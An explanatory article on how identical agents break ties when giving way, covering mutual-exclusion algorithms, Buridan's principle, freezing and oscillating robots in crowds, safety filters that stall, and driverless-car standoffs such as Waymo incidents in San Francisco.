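In Dijkstra's courteous attempt, a program gave way by lowering its flag, which left no record of which one had yielded. Peterson's algorithm records the latest offer in the variable *turn*. Dekker's older algorithm, from 1959, has a similar variable, but a program changes it only on leaving the critical section, so its starting value decides the first tie. In Peterson's algorithm the starting value doesn't matter, because each program writes to *turn* before reading it.

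### The order of two writes

Peterson's programs have the same instructions, and their names give neither of them priority. The computer's memory separates them. Even if they do everything else in step, when both write to the same variable, the memory puts the writes in some order, and the later one overwrites the earlier.

Spronck and Luttik (2023), in *Process-Algebraic Models of Multi-Writer Multi-Reader Non-Atomic Registers*, tested what happens without that order. They let reads and writes overlap in time, with unpredictable results, and used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of an algorithm. It found a run in which both of Peterson's programs entered the critical section at once. In that run, the two writes to *turn* overlapped, one program also read *turn* while the other was writing to it, and each read the value that let it in. The fault disappeared when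 Spronck and Luttik made *turn* alone behave as if its reads and writes happened one after another, even though the flags were still unreliable. Van Glabbeek (2021), in *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, wrote that he knew of nobody who had found such a failure in the 40 years before Spronck did.

The dining philosophers can't use this trick to get around Lehmann and Rabin's theorem. If they ran Peterson's algorithm at every chopstick, each would take the uncontested chopstick on the left and then wait for the one on the right.

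Lamport objected that algorithms that rely on ordered memory don't fully solve the problem, because keeping two writes apart is itself a kind of mutual exclusion. His "bakery" algorithm doesn't need ordered memory. Each program takes a number higher than any it can see, as customers do in a shop, and the program with the lowest number goes first. The algorithm works even if, in Lamport's example, a program reads a number while it is changing from 9 to 10 and gets 2496. But it needs another asymmetry, a fixed ranking among programs that arrive at the same time.

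Ordered memory can also bring back waiting, at the level of individual reads and writes. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck, 2026) points out that reads and writes take time, so if they can't overlap, one has to wait for another. A program that keeps checking a flag might therefore delay the other program's attempt to change it. Spronck and Luttik cite a proof by van Glabbeek that algorithms can't guarantee freedom from starvation if they depend on ordered memory and assume nothing about speeds.

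### Buridan's Principle

The memory has to put one of two writes first, however close together they arrive. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no device can be certain of doing this within a fixed time. The name comes from the problem of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose one bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at a point *x* between them. Let *A*(*x*) be its position after an hour. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*(0) = 0 and *A*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so *A*(*x*) never jumps as *x* varies. *A*(*x*) therefore takes every value between 0 and 1, which means the ass is still between the bales after an hour for a range of starting points. The same holds for a day or a year. In general, nothing can guarantee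 a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously.

Lamport applies this to two people, Alice and Bob, who walk towards each other and have to choose a side. If they can stop, they can avoid colliding, but there is no limit on how long they may take to get past each other. A driver who has to decide whether to cross before a train reaches a level crossing is in more danger, because a driver who hesitates may be on the tracks when the train arrives.

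Lamport argues that a default, such as waiting whenever you can't decide, doesn't solve the problem, because you would then have to decide whether you can decide, and that choice has a borderline too. Random disturbances don't guarantee a decision either. They would make it impossible to keep Buridan's ass undecided on purpose, but a random nudge is as likely to push it towards the balance point as away from it.

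Two programs can avoid having to decide who goes first by strictly alternating, and Lamport notes elsewhere that such a scheme can work within a fixed time. If two people alternated at a doorway, though, one would have to wait for the other even when the other didn't want to go through, and Dijkstra ruled out solutions of that kind.

The principle depends on continuity, and *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* objects that continuity must be proved for each kind of device, since some reasonable mathematical models do allow a perfectly reliable device. Lamport accepts that no experiment could show that a decision has no time limit. He concludes that, in practice, a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible. He thinks some computers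 probably failed once or twice a week because of this problem before engineers knew about it.

### But real agents are never identical

Exact ties are rare in practice, since one person usually arrives a little earlier or stands a little further to the left. But a physical difference like this helps only if the agents' rule gives them different roles because of it.

Agents can differ in ways that don't help them decide who moves first. *A Survey on Open Problems for Mobile Robots* (Bandettini, Luporini and Viglietta, 2011) describes robots that have no names, can't communicate and all run the same deterministic algorithm. They must gather at a point that nobody has chosen in advance. One method draws the smallest circle that encloses all the robots and lets the one nearest its centre move first. This often works for larger groups, but two robots are always equally far from the centre, so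 this method can't choose between them. Although they stand in different places, each sees the same thing, a single robot some distance away.

The survey reports that no algorithm can guarantee that two such robots meet if they don't always move at the same time, even if they remember everything they have seen. If each heads for the other's position, they swap places whenever both move. If they head for the midpoint instead but move one at a time, each move only halves the gap between them, so they never meet.

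Even a usable difference may take time to have a visible effect. Suppose two walkers each lean away from the side the other is on, which doubles the sideways gap between their paths every half-second. They can pass once the gap reaches one metre. This takes 3.3 seconds from a starting gap of 1 centimetre and 5 seconds from 1 millimetre. If starting gaps are spread evenly between zero and one metre, the walkers still can't pass after five seconds in about one encounter in a thousand. The objection is largely correct for walkers like these, because their rule makes small differences grow.

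Other rules preserve a difference in timing between the agents. Suppose A and B each switch on a light to claim a doorway and enter once the light has been on for half a second. An agent that sees the other's light switches off its own, then tries again one second after seeing the other's light go out. Each agent takes 0.3 seconds to notice a change, and A switches on its light 0.1 seconds before B.

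| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | A switches on |
| 0.1 | B switches on |
| 0.3 | B notices A's light and switches off |
| 0.4 | A notices B's light and switches off |
| 0.6 | A notices that B's light is out |
| 0.7 | B notices that A's light is out |
| 1.6 | A switches on again |
| 1.7 | B switches on again |

A is first by a tenth of a second every time, but it never gets through. A head start of 0.2 seconds would have been enough, because A's light would then have been on for half a second before A noticed B's.

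Giving way can also remove a large initial difference. Suppose two vehicles are approaching a narrow gap from opposite ends, and one is 8 metres closer. If the vehicle further away slows down, the lead grows and it is soon clear which goes first. But if the closer one slows down in proportion to its lead to let the other go first, the lead might halve every second. After five seconds it would be down to 25 centimetres, and the vehicles would reach the gap almost together.

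## Why do cautious robots freeze or sway from side to side?

A robot can get stuck in a crowd even when everyone around it would make room. Its planner, the program that chooses its path, predicts where people will walk and looks for a route that avoids them. If every route forward looks unsafe, the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They studied one robot among people, but two cautious robots can also stop each other. Some collision-avoidance rules make robots swerve back and forth or stall face to face.

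### When every path looks unsafe

One apparent cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will walk. A simple planner assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, and it allows for an error that grows with time. If its estimate of a person's sideways speed is typically wrong by 0.3 metres per second, its predicted position is typically wrong by 0.3 metres after one second and 1.5 metres after five. A planner that keeps twice the typical error clear on both sides must then avoid a strip 6 metres wide per person at five seconds, so a few people are enough to rule out a whole dining hall.

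Some researchers therefore built more accurate models of how people walk. Others held the predicted error at a small fixed value, because the robot would soon make a new plan anyway. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that neither is enough in a dense crowd. Even a robot that knows exactly where four people will walk has no free path if they come towards it side by side, with gaps between them narrower than the robot. It has to stop or retreat, although the people would have let it through.

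The planner scores each possible path by adding penalties for collisions to its length, then picks the path with the lowest average score over everything that people might do. If the prediction is exact, the score depends only on the robot's path and the known paths of the people. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area, so the lowest available score can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall. Once the known paths fill the floor, more accurate predictions won't help. Uncertainty makes the problem worse because the planner has to account for a larger area where each person might be. Trautman accepts that good predictions are enough when the crowd is sparse.

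In this argument, an "exact" forecast correctly predicts where people would walk if the robot had no effect on them. It doesn't account for people stepping aside. In Trautman's tracking data, for example, a group of pedestrians walking abreast opened a gap when someone came the other way. A planner that leaves this out assumes that everyone else's path is fixed and only its own can change, so it effectively gives way to everybody, even if nobody programmed it to be polite.

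### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman rejects the opposite assumption, that people will clear whatever path the robot picks, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He and Krause instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted its path together with everyone else's.

Their model uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. Here, each one describes the paths that a particular person, or the robot, might take. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the formula for the joint model, known as *interacting Gaussian processes*. It multiplies the separate forecasts together and then multiplies the result by an interaction term for every pair of agents at every time step:

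interaction term = 1 − *α* exp(−*d* / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two agents, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. The term is near 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 1 − *α* when they are in the same place. The model therefore assigns a low probability to combinations of paths that bring people too close together.

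In a simplified example of how this creates room, a robot and a person approach head-on and need to be 1 metre apart sideways when they pass. Suppose that, without the interaction term, the likelihood of someone stepping aside by *x* metres is proportional to exp(−2*x*²), so large sidesteps are unlikely.

- If the robot moves over by the whole metre and the person goes straight, the relative likelihood is exp(−2) = 0.14.
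- If each moves over by half a metre, it is exp(−0.5) × exp(−0.5) = 0.37.

Both options leave the same distance between the robot and the person as they pass, so the model ranks the shared one higher. If there are walls 60 centimetres from each one's preferred route, a planner that predicts the person will go straight can't find a path, but the joint model still can.

The robot takes the first step of its part in the most probable combination, then looks again and recalculates. If the person keeps walking straight, the evidence gradually outweighs the model's prediction that they will co-operate, and the robot looks for a way around.

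### 488 trips through a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the model at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, customers hardly noticed the robot's first body, so the team rebuilt it at about the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs over about three months.

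The experiment compared two versions of the joint model with a noncooperative planner, which predicted each person's movements separately and assumed nobody would react to the robot. One joint version assumed each person had a single known destination, and the other allowed for several. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

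| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, single destination | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Joint, several destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density because the joint planners made a larger share of their runs in thin crowds. It applies each planner's unsafe rate at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of densities. After this adjustment, the better joint planner was unsafe about half as often as the noncooperative one, compared with less than a third as often in the raw figures. The advantage is still large, but the joint planners made only a few runs in the densest crowds.

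With the noncooperative planner, the robot rarely stood still. It tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to keep it safe. Trautman and colleagues regard this as another form of freezing, because the robot was making a wide detour around people who would have moved.

A simpler "reactive" planner drove only in a straight line and chose the highest safe speed, up to 0.3 metres per second. It had no unsafe runs, but it froze once the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, and waited for the crowd to thin out. Its design exaggerated the problem because it couldn't steer around anyone.

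People operating the robot by remote control did better than any planner, though Trautman and colleagues report that the best joint planner performed about as well as they did at densities near 1 person per square metre, which in this study means a crowd standing shoulder to shoulder. The planner came closer to the operators in travel time than in safety. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed, and even the human operators found it extremely hard to get through.

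### When the other agent is also a robot

The cafeteria had only one robot, so people could make up for its mistakes, but they could also make things worse. One customer noticed the robot turning on the spot to find a clear path and kept stepping in front of it for fun.

If a second robot replaces the person between the walls, both robots can freeze. Each has 60 centimetres of room to the side and needs a gap of 1 metre. If both have noncooperative planners, each treats the other's path as fixed, finds that it can't make the whole gap alone, and stops. They could have made the gap together if each had moved over by half a metre. Trautman asks readers to imagine a whole room of such agents, all trying to move along the wall.

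At a doorway, the same kind of planner can instead produce the start-and-stop pattern, because each robot predicts that the other will keep doing what it is doing now.

Two robots with joint planners would have a better chance, because each expects the other to do its share. But a head-on meeting has two equally good joint plans, passing on the left and passing on the right. Each robot may carry out its half of a different plan, as Regan's co-operators can in such a case. New observations could bring them into agreement or make both change sides at once. The cafeteria study can't show how often either would happen.

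### Turning away and turning back

Robots can oscillate even in open space. Many avoid each other using a *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity. At each step, a robot chooses the velocity outside this set that is closest to its preferred velocity. This change is enough to avoid the collision on its own, so if both robots make it, they overcorrect.

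As an example, two robots 10 metres apart are driving straight at each other, each at 1 metre per second. They will meet after 5 seconds and need a sideways gap of 1 metre to pass. To keep the arithmetic simple, both hold their forward speed and choose a new sideways speed once a second. Whenever they need to swerve, each goes to its own left.

| Time (seconds) | Sideways gap so far | Gap that each predicts if it goes straight | Sideways speed that each chooses |
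|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 1 | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 3 | 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 | 1.2 m | They pass | |

At the start, each robot calculates that it must move sideways at 0.2 metres per second to create the whole gap by itself. A second later, each detects the other swerving and predicts that the other will keep doing so. Going straight now looks safe, so both turn back, which means neither is making the gap and both have to swerve again. In this example they do pass each other, but only after turning away three times and turning back twice.

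In 2008 van den Berg and colleagues proposed the *reciprocal velocity obstacle*, which gives each robot half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. Each robot changes its velocity only halfway toward one that would avoid the collision without the other's help. A robot with current velocity *v* may therefore choose a new velocity *v*′ if 2*v*′ − *v* lies outside the ordinary velocity obstacle. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) describes this method as immune to the oscillations of the older one.

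In the example, each robot now chooses a sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second. The gap grows by 0.2 metres per second and reaches exactly 1 metre when they meet. After one second, each robot checks whether it could go straight. With *v*′ = 0 and *v* = 0.1, the test gives a sideways speed of −0.1, which cancels the other robot's contribution to the gap. Going straight therefore still counts as a collision, and both robots keep their course.

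### The reciprocal dance

Equal shares help only if the robots choose compatible sides. Suppose that they start in the same positions but both swerve towards the north wall, one to its left and the other to its right. If they follow the reciprocal rule from then on, always choosing the smallest sideways speed that passes the test, this is what happens:

| Time (seconds) | Sideways speed that both choose | Sideways gap |
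|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m/s north | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 m/s south | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 m/s north | 0 |
| 3 | 0.11 m/s south | 0 |
| 4 | 0.39 m/s north | 0 |

After the first second, each robot sees the other going north, so a slight turn to the south looks like the easiest way past. Both turn south, and the gap between them stays at zero. The swerves tend to get larger because the robots have less and less time to open a gap. Real robots could also brake, which would turn the near collision into a standoff. Roboticists call this repeated swerving the *reciprocal dance*, and two people do the same thing when they both sidestep the same way in a corridor.

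The rule also depends on the other agent doing its half. In this example, if one robot never swerves, the other keeps increasing its sideways speed as it replans but makes a gap of only 97 centimetres. A slightly larger safety margin would make up the shortfall.

Trautman and colleagues tried reciprocal velocity obstacles in the cafeteria and found that the robot didn't respond to a single person walking directly at it. They attribute this erratic behaviour to noisy tracking, and add that people don't choose velocities in the way the method assumes. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, points out that a widely used successor, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), still has each agent take half of the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

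### Safety filters that stall

Another way to prevent collisions is to put a safety filter between a robot's ordinary controller and its wheels. The controller asks for a velocity that leads to the goal, and the filter changes it as little as it can while keeping the robot safe. Grover and colleagues study filters that use a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive when the robots are safe and zero at the limit of safety. For two robots at a distance *D* with a required separation *S*, it is

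*h* = *D*² − *S*²

The filters don't let *h* fall faster than the rate *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant the designer chooses. The robots can therefore approach each other quickly when far apart, but have to slow down as *h* nears zero. Each robot is responsible for half of the limit.

Suppose two robots are driving straight at each other, and each has its goal behind the other. Let *S* be 1 metre and *γ* be 1 per second. If both filters are active when the robots are 2 metres apart, *h* starts at 3 and then falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every second. The robots begin by closing at 0.75 metres per second. Five seconds later they are 1.01 metres apart and closing at 1 centimetre per second, and they keep slowing down, so they never collide but also never reach their goals.

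The robots have room to drive around each other, but nothing makes them turn. The controller outputs a velocity straight towards the goal, and the filter only reduces the part of it that points at the other robot, so the result has no sideways component. Grover and colleagues compare this to a balance of forces in which the goal pulls each robot forward and the other robot pushes it back equally hard.

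They prove that two robots lined up with their goals in this way will always stall, even if one controller is much more aggressive and its robot reaches its limit earlier. This goes beyond the symmetry argument, which covers only agents with the same rule and the same view. The difference in aggressiveness affects only how fast the robots approach each other, and to avoid stalling they need something that makes them turn.

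In open space, two robots are unlikely to line up perfectly enough to deadlock. Sensor noise kept Grover and colleagues from producing this deadlock with real robots, so they placed two in a stalled position to test their remedy. But three real robots did get stuck, and someone had to intervene by hand. Larger groups can also get stuck in more ways. Grover and colleagues counted 4 possible patterns of robots holding each other back in a group of three, and 18 in a group of four.

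A small random push can free stalled robots, but their controller may stop them again. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots detect the deadlock, circle around each other at the minimum safe distance until they have swapped places, and drive on. They prove that two robots using this method will reach their goals without getting stuck again, and say that the proof extends easily to three. The robots have to circle in the same direction, so the method works only if all of them follow the same procedure.

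In large groups, a little randomness may still help, even without such a guarantee. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (2025) reports, based on theory and robot experiments, that less direct, more random paths can break up jams and let more agents reach their goals. It also calculates how much randomness works best at a given density.

### Changing speed instead of direction

Circling does not help robots at a narrow doorway. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such places in which the robots change only their speeds. It defines a "social mini-game" as an encounter in which robots would occupy the same space for some time if each followed its preferred path, and have no equally good path that avoids the conflict. Doorways, hallways and intersections are typical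 settings.

The robots detect a likely deadlock from the angle between two arrows. One points from robot 1 to robot 2, and the other gives the velocity of robot 1 relative to robot 2. With positions *p*₁ and *p*₂ and velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂, the angle is

*ℓ* = arccos [ (*p*₂ − *p*₁) · (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / ( |*p*₂ − *p*₁| |*v*₁ − *v*₂| ) ]

Two robots might approach a doorway from equal distances, each heading towards it at 45 degrees to the line between them. In that case, *ℓ* is 0 if their speeds are equal and about 0.32 radians (18 degrees) if one is twice as fast as the other. Chandra and colleagues use a threshold of about 0.3, below which the robots adjust their speeds.

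The factor of two comes from the time a robot needs to clear the doorway. If both robots have length *L* and are a distance *d* from the doorway, one has to travel *d* + *L* before the other has travelled *d*, so it must be at least 1 + *L*/*d* times as fast. For robots half a metre long, this ratio is 1.25 at a distance of 2 metres and 2 at half a metre. Robots that act early therefore need a smaller difference in speed.

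The method decides which robot goes first by finding the smallest combined change to their speeds that makes one robot twice as fast as the other. If their speeds are 1.0 and 0.9 metres per second, the new speeds are 1.16 and 0.58. The robot that was slightly faster goes first, so a small accidental difference gives the two robots different roles.

If the speeds are exactly equal, both orders of passing require equally small changes, so the method can't choose between them. The robots then bid in a central auction, and the highest bidder goes first. Chandra and colleagues say this is rarely necessary. Measurement errors may be a more common problem, because two robots with nearly equal speeds could disagree about which is faster, and both might slow down. Chandra and colleagues leave errors in observing a neighbour's speed to future work.

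Robots moving at different speeds can still collide if their distances from the doorway also differ. A robot 2 metres away moving at 2 metres per second will arrive at the same time as one 1 metre away moving at 1 metre per second. In that case the robots need to compare arrival times, because the ratio of their speeds isn't enough to predict a collision.

### Results at doorways and intersections

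Chandra and colleagues simulated two robots at a doorway, an intersection and a hallway. Three methods that had no way of resolving deadlocks, including a version of ORCA and a planner with control barrier functions, deadlocked in every trial in all three places. The speed-changing method had no deadlocks or collisions.

Most of the methods that could resolve deadlocks also avoided them completely, so the advantage of changing speed over these methods was smoother movement. At the doorway, robots using random pushes strayed 1.87 metres from their preferred paths, compared with 0.09 metres for robots that changed speed. The team also tested small cars, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot at a real doorway. In one set of five speed combinations, the cars got through with the three that satisfied the factor-of-two rule and failed with the other two.

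People may not slow down or speed up as the method requires, so a robot that meets a person makes the whole adjustment itself. If the robot is slower, it drops to half the person's speed or less, and if it is faster, it tries to reach twice the person's speed, up to its own limit. In a demonstration at an intersection, the robot sped up and went first when it detected a person slowing down. A robot with a standard planner stopped in front of the person and moved only after the person stepped back.

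In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) combined the same symmetry test with a safety filter that works directly on point clouds, the sets of distance measurements from a laser scanner or depth camera. They simulated two small flying robots and ran each method 50 times at a doorway and 50 times at an intersection.

| Method | Doorway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| LIVEPOINT | 50 successes | 50 successes |
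| LIVEPOINT without the symmetry test | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| ORCA | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| Planner with control barrier functions | 50 collisions | 50 deadlocks |

LIVEPOINT detected the conflict early and slowed one robot down. One robot went through the doorway at an average of 1.03 units per second, and the other followed at 0.31. They reached their goals after 9.1 and 11.7 seconds.

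Most of the failures are collisions, so they don't directly confirm that safety filters stall. The same type of planner that deadlocked at the doorway in the earlier study collided there in this one. A symmetric approach leads to failure in both studies, but the kind of failure seems to depend on how the programmers implemented and tuned the method.

The simulation may also have made the task easier. LIVEPOINT updates the robots one after the other, so the second robot can respond to what the first has just done. This order could give the robots different roles, as with the agents who responded in turn at the doorway. Updating the robots at the same moment would be a harder test.

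### How often do robots freeze now?

Researchers still treat freezing as an open problem, and some now measure it directly. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports a "freezing frequency", the percentage of time steps in which the robot's velocity is zero. This is easy to compare between methods in the same simulation, but it doesn't distinguish a sensible pause from getting stuck. It also misses oscillation, because a robot that sways from side to side keeps moving.

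How the simulated people behave matters as much as how freezing is measured. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses the CrowdNav++ benchmark, in which a robot crosses a 12-metre square with 20 people in it. The people use ORCA to avoid each other but don't react to the robot. This prevents the robot from doing well by relying on people to move out of its way. It also makes true the assumption Trautman criticised, that people never make room for the robot. A robot trained only in this setting never experiences co-operation, so it can't learn to expect it. *HiCrowd* includes a test in which pedestrians do react to the robot, so a freezing rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

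Differing and unreported crowd densities make it even harder to tell how much rarer freezing has become since the cafeteria study. The CrowdNav++ square has 0.14 people per square metre, about a quarter of the density at which the reactive planner stopped in the cafeteria. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, so it's unclear whether the methods would work in denser crowds than their developers used. Tests with one robot in a simulated crowd also can't show what happens when two cautious robots meet, whether or not the simulated people make room.

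## What has happened when driverless cars gave way on real roads?

Driverless cars have held up traffic many times, but giving way explains only some of these cases. Most of the evidence is bystander video, which shows where the cars were and how they moved, but not what their software predicted or why they waited. Companies have records that could show this, but they seldom publish them. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 is an exception, because a state regulator asked the robotaxi company Waymo to explain what happened.

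### Google's car at a four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, every driver has to stop, and whoever stopped first goes first. In 2009, one of Google's test cars couldn't get through a four-way stop. According to The Week, which quotes the New York Times, the car kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

The car kept waiting because it treated every vehicle that crept forward as having priority. The other drivers got through, so this was starvation rather than deadlock.

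Smithsonian Magazine describes a case in which a Google car reached a four-way stop before a cyclist and had the right of way. The cyclist waited in a track stand, balancing with small movements instead of putting a foot down. After several seconds the car started to go, but it stopped again as soon as the bicycle rolled forward an inch. Both were giving way, and the car responded to the cyclist's balancing as if he were setting off. The story comes from the cyclist's post on a forum, so it is good evidence of what he intended but weaker evidence of what the car was doing.

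By 2015, Google's engineers thought their cars were too careful. Fortune (2015) quotes Chris Urmson, who led the project, calling the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". It also reports that in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, a human driver had run into the back of the Google car. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reports that Google taught the cars to inch forward at a four-way stop to show that they were going next. This works well when the other driver is a person who is prepared to wait, but if two such cars arrived together and both inched forward, the signal wouldn't show which one should go first.

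### The price of never risking a collision

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, built a game-theoretic model of two cars, or a car and a pedestrian, approaching an unmarked crossing. Each moves along a row of squares, and at every turn both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. They can communicate only through their positions. Each loses a little for every turn the journey takes and a great deal if they collide. The model is called *sequential Chicken* because the players face a new game of Chicken at every turn until one is clearly ahead.

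A simplified version of the problem shows how to solve it. Two cars are level with each other and have five turns left to choose their speeds. As soon as they choose different speeds, the faster one gets ahead and will pass first, and the slower one loses 1 for the delay. If they choose the same speed on all five turns, they collide and each loses 100.

The solution starts from the last turn. If each car goes fast with probability *p*, a car loses 100*p* on average by going fast and *p* + 100(1 − *p*) by going slow. These are equal at *p* = 100/199, just over one half, and the average loss is then about 50. This average loss replaces the 100 in the same calculation for the turn before, and so on back to the first turn.

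| Turns left | Chance that each goes fast | Average loss for each car if still level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 52% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 51% | 12.9 |
| 2 | 51% | 25.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.3 |

The cars match on all five turns, and so collide, about 3% of the time. Real drivers can brake to a halt, so this is not an estimate for any actual road. Fox and colleagues conclude more generally that when position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both players includes some chance of a collision. They suggest that other kinds of signal could reduce that chance.

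Suppose one of the cars always goes slow and the other driver knows it. The other driver always goes fast, nobody collides, and the yielding car loses only 1. But at a busy crossing, each road user who follows can do the same, so a car that never risks contact makes no progress as long as people keep coming.

Even a very small risk that a car won't stop can keep people from stepping out in front of it. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by stepping out instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 if the car fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of the car failing to stop is below 1 in 1,001. This pedestrian would wait for human drivers who fail to stop one time in 500, but would step out in front of a car that was certain to stop. A very safe car therefore gives people a reason to take advantage of it, and a company could not ethically fix this by programming the car to occasionally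 fail to brake.

The model probably overstates the problem, since many people also wait out of habit, politeness or respect for the law. But some don't, like the customer who kept stepping in front of Trautman's cafeteria robot for fun.

### Two Waymos at a narrow passage

In July 2024 Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, posted a video on X of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues, who include Foerster, describe the scene in an appendix to their 2026 paper on zero-shot coordination. They write that the cars hesitated at a narrow passage, "each attempting to yield to the other", and call the result a deadlock. The paper's narrow-tunnel game copies the scene.

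Of all the recorded incidents, this one best fits the explanation that each car was giving way to the other. The two cars belonged to one company, presumably ran the same software, and faced each other across the same gap, so they were nearly symmetric. But the explanation is the researchers' interpretation of a video. Two cars that had each stopped for another reason, such as doubt about whether the gap was wide enough, could have looked much the same.

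Other clips are harder to interpret. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes two cars that met in a street with room for only one and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. The person who uploaded the clip called it "10 minutes of amusement". The edging forward and hesitating could mean that the cars were giving way to each other or that both were trying to squeeze through. Miami New Times reports that somebody filmed two Waymos sitting motionless at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic built up behind them. That video lasts 21 seconds, too short to show whether either car was stuck, let alone why.

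### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars had become less polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo used to wait when it reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco required this, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

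Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. He said that a person would go around the truck, and that Waymo's cars now do too. One regular passenger had stopped taking Waymos downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, but she told Bindley that she now finds them at least as good as an Uber driver.

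Others were less pleased with how Waymos drove. One startled a pedestrian in a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn. Bindley also reports that a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and soon afterwards changed lanes without signalling. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop completely.

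Waymo told Bindley that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall, but it doesn't show the effect of the change in driving style, because the figure doesn't separate the newer driving from the older.

More assertive driving helps with human drivers who would otherwise push in, and it should make long waits between two Waymos rarer, but it doesn't settle which of two identical cars goes first. If the selfish agents in the doorway game each went half the time instead of one time in five, both would yield in 25% of encounters instead of 64%, but both would go in 25% instead of 4%. Cars can brake, so most of those double starts would lead to another attempt rather than a crash.

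### When every car asks for help

In December 2025, two incidents in San Francisco looked like standoffs between Waymos. In the first, on 6 December, three of them blocked a residential street, and a video of it spread widely. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) noted that two of the cars appeared to have hit each other. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reported that Waymo confirmed this. The two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning around in a dead-end street, and the third couldn't get past, so the blockage was not caused by cars giving way to each other.

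The second was much bigger. On 20 December a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how the day went:

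| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12 pm | The first signals go dark, and cars cross without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |

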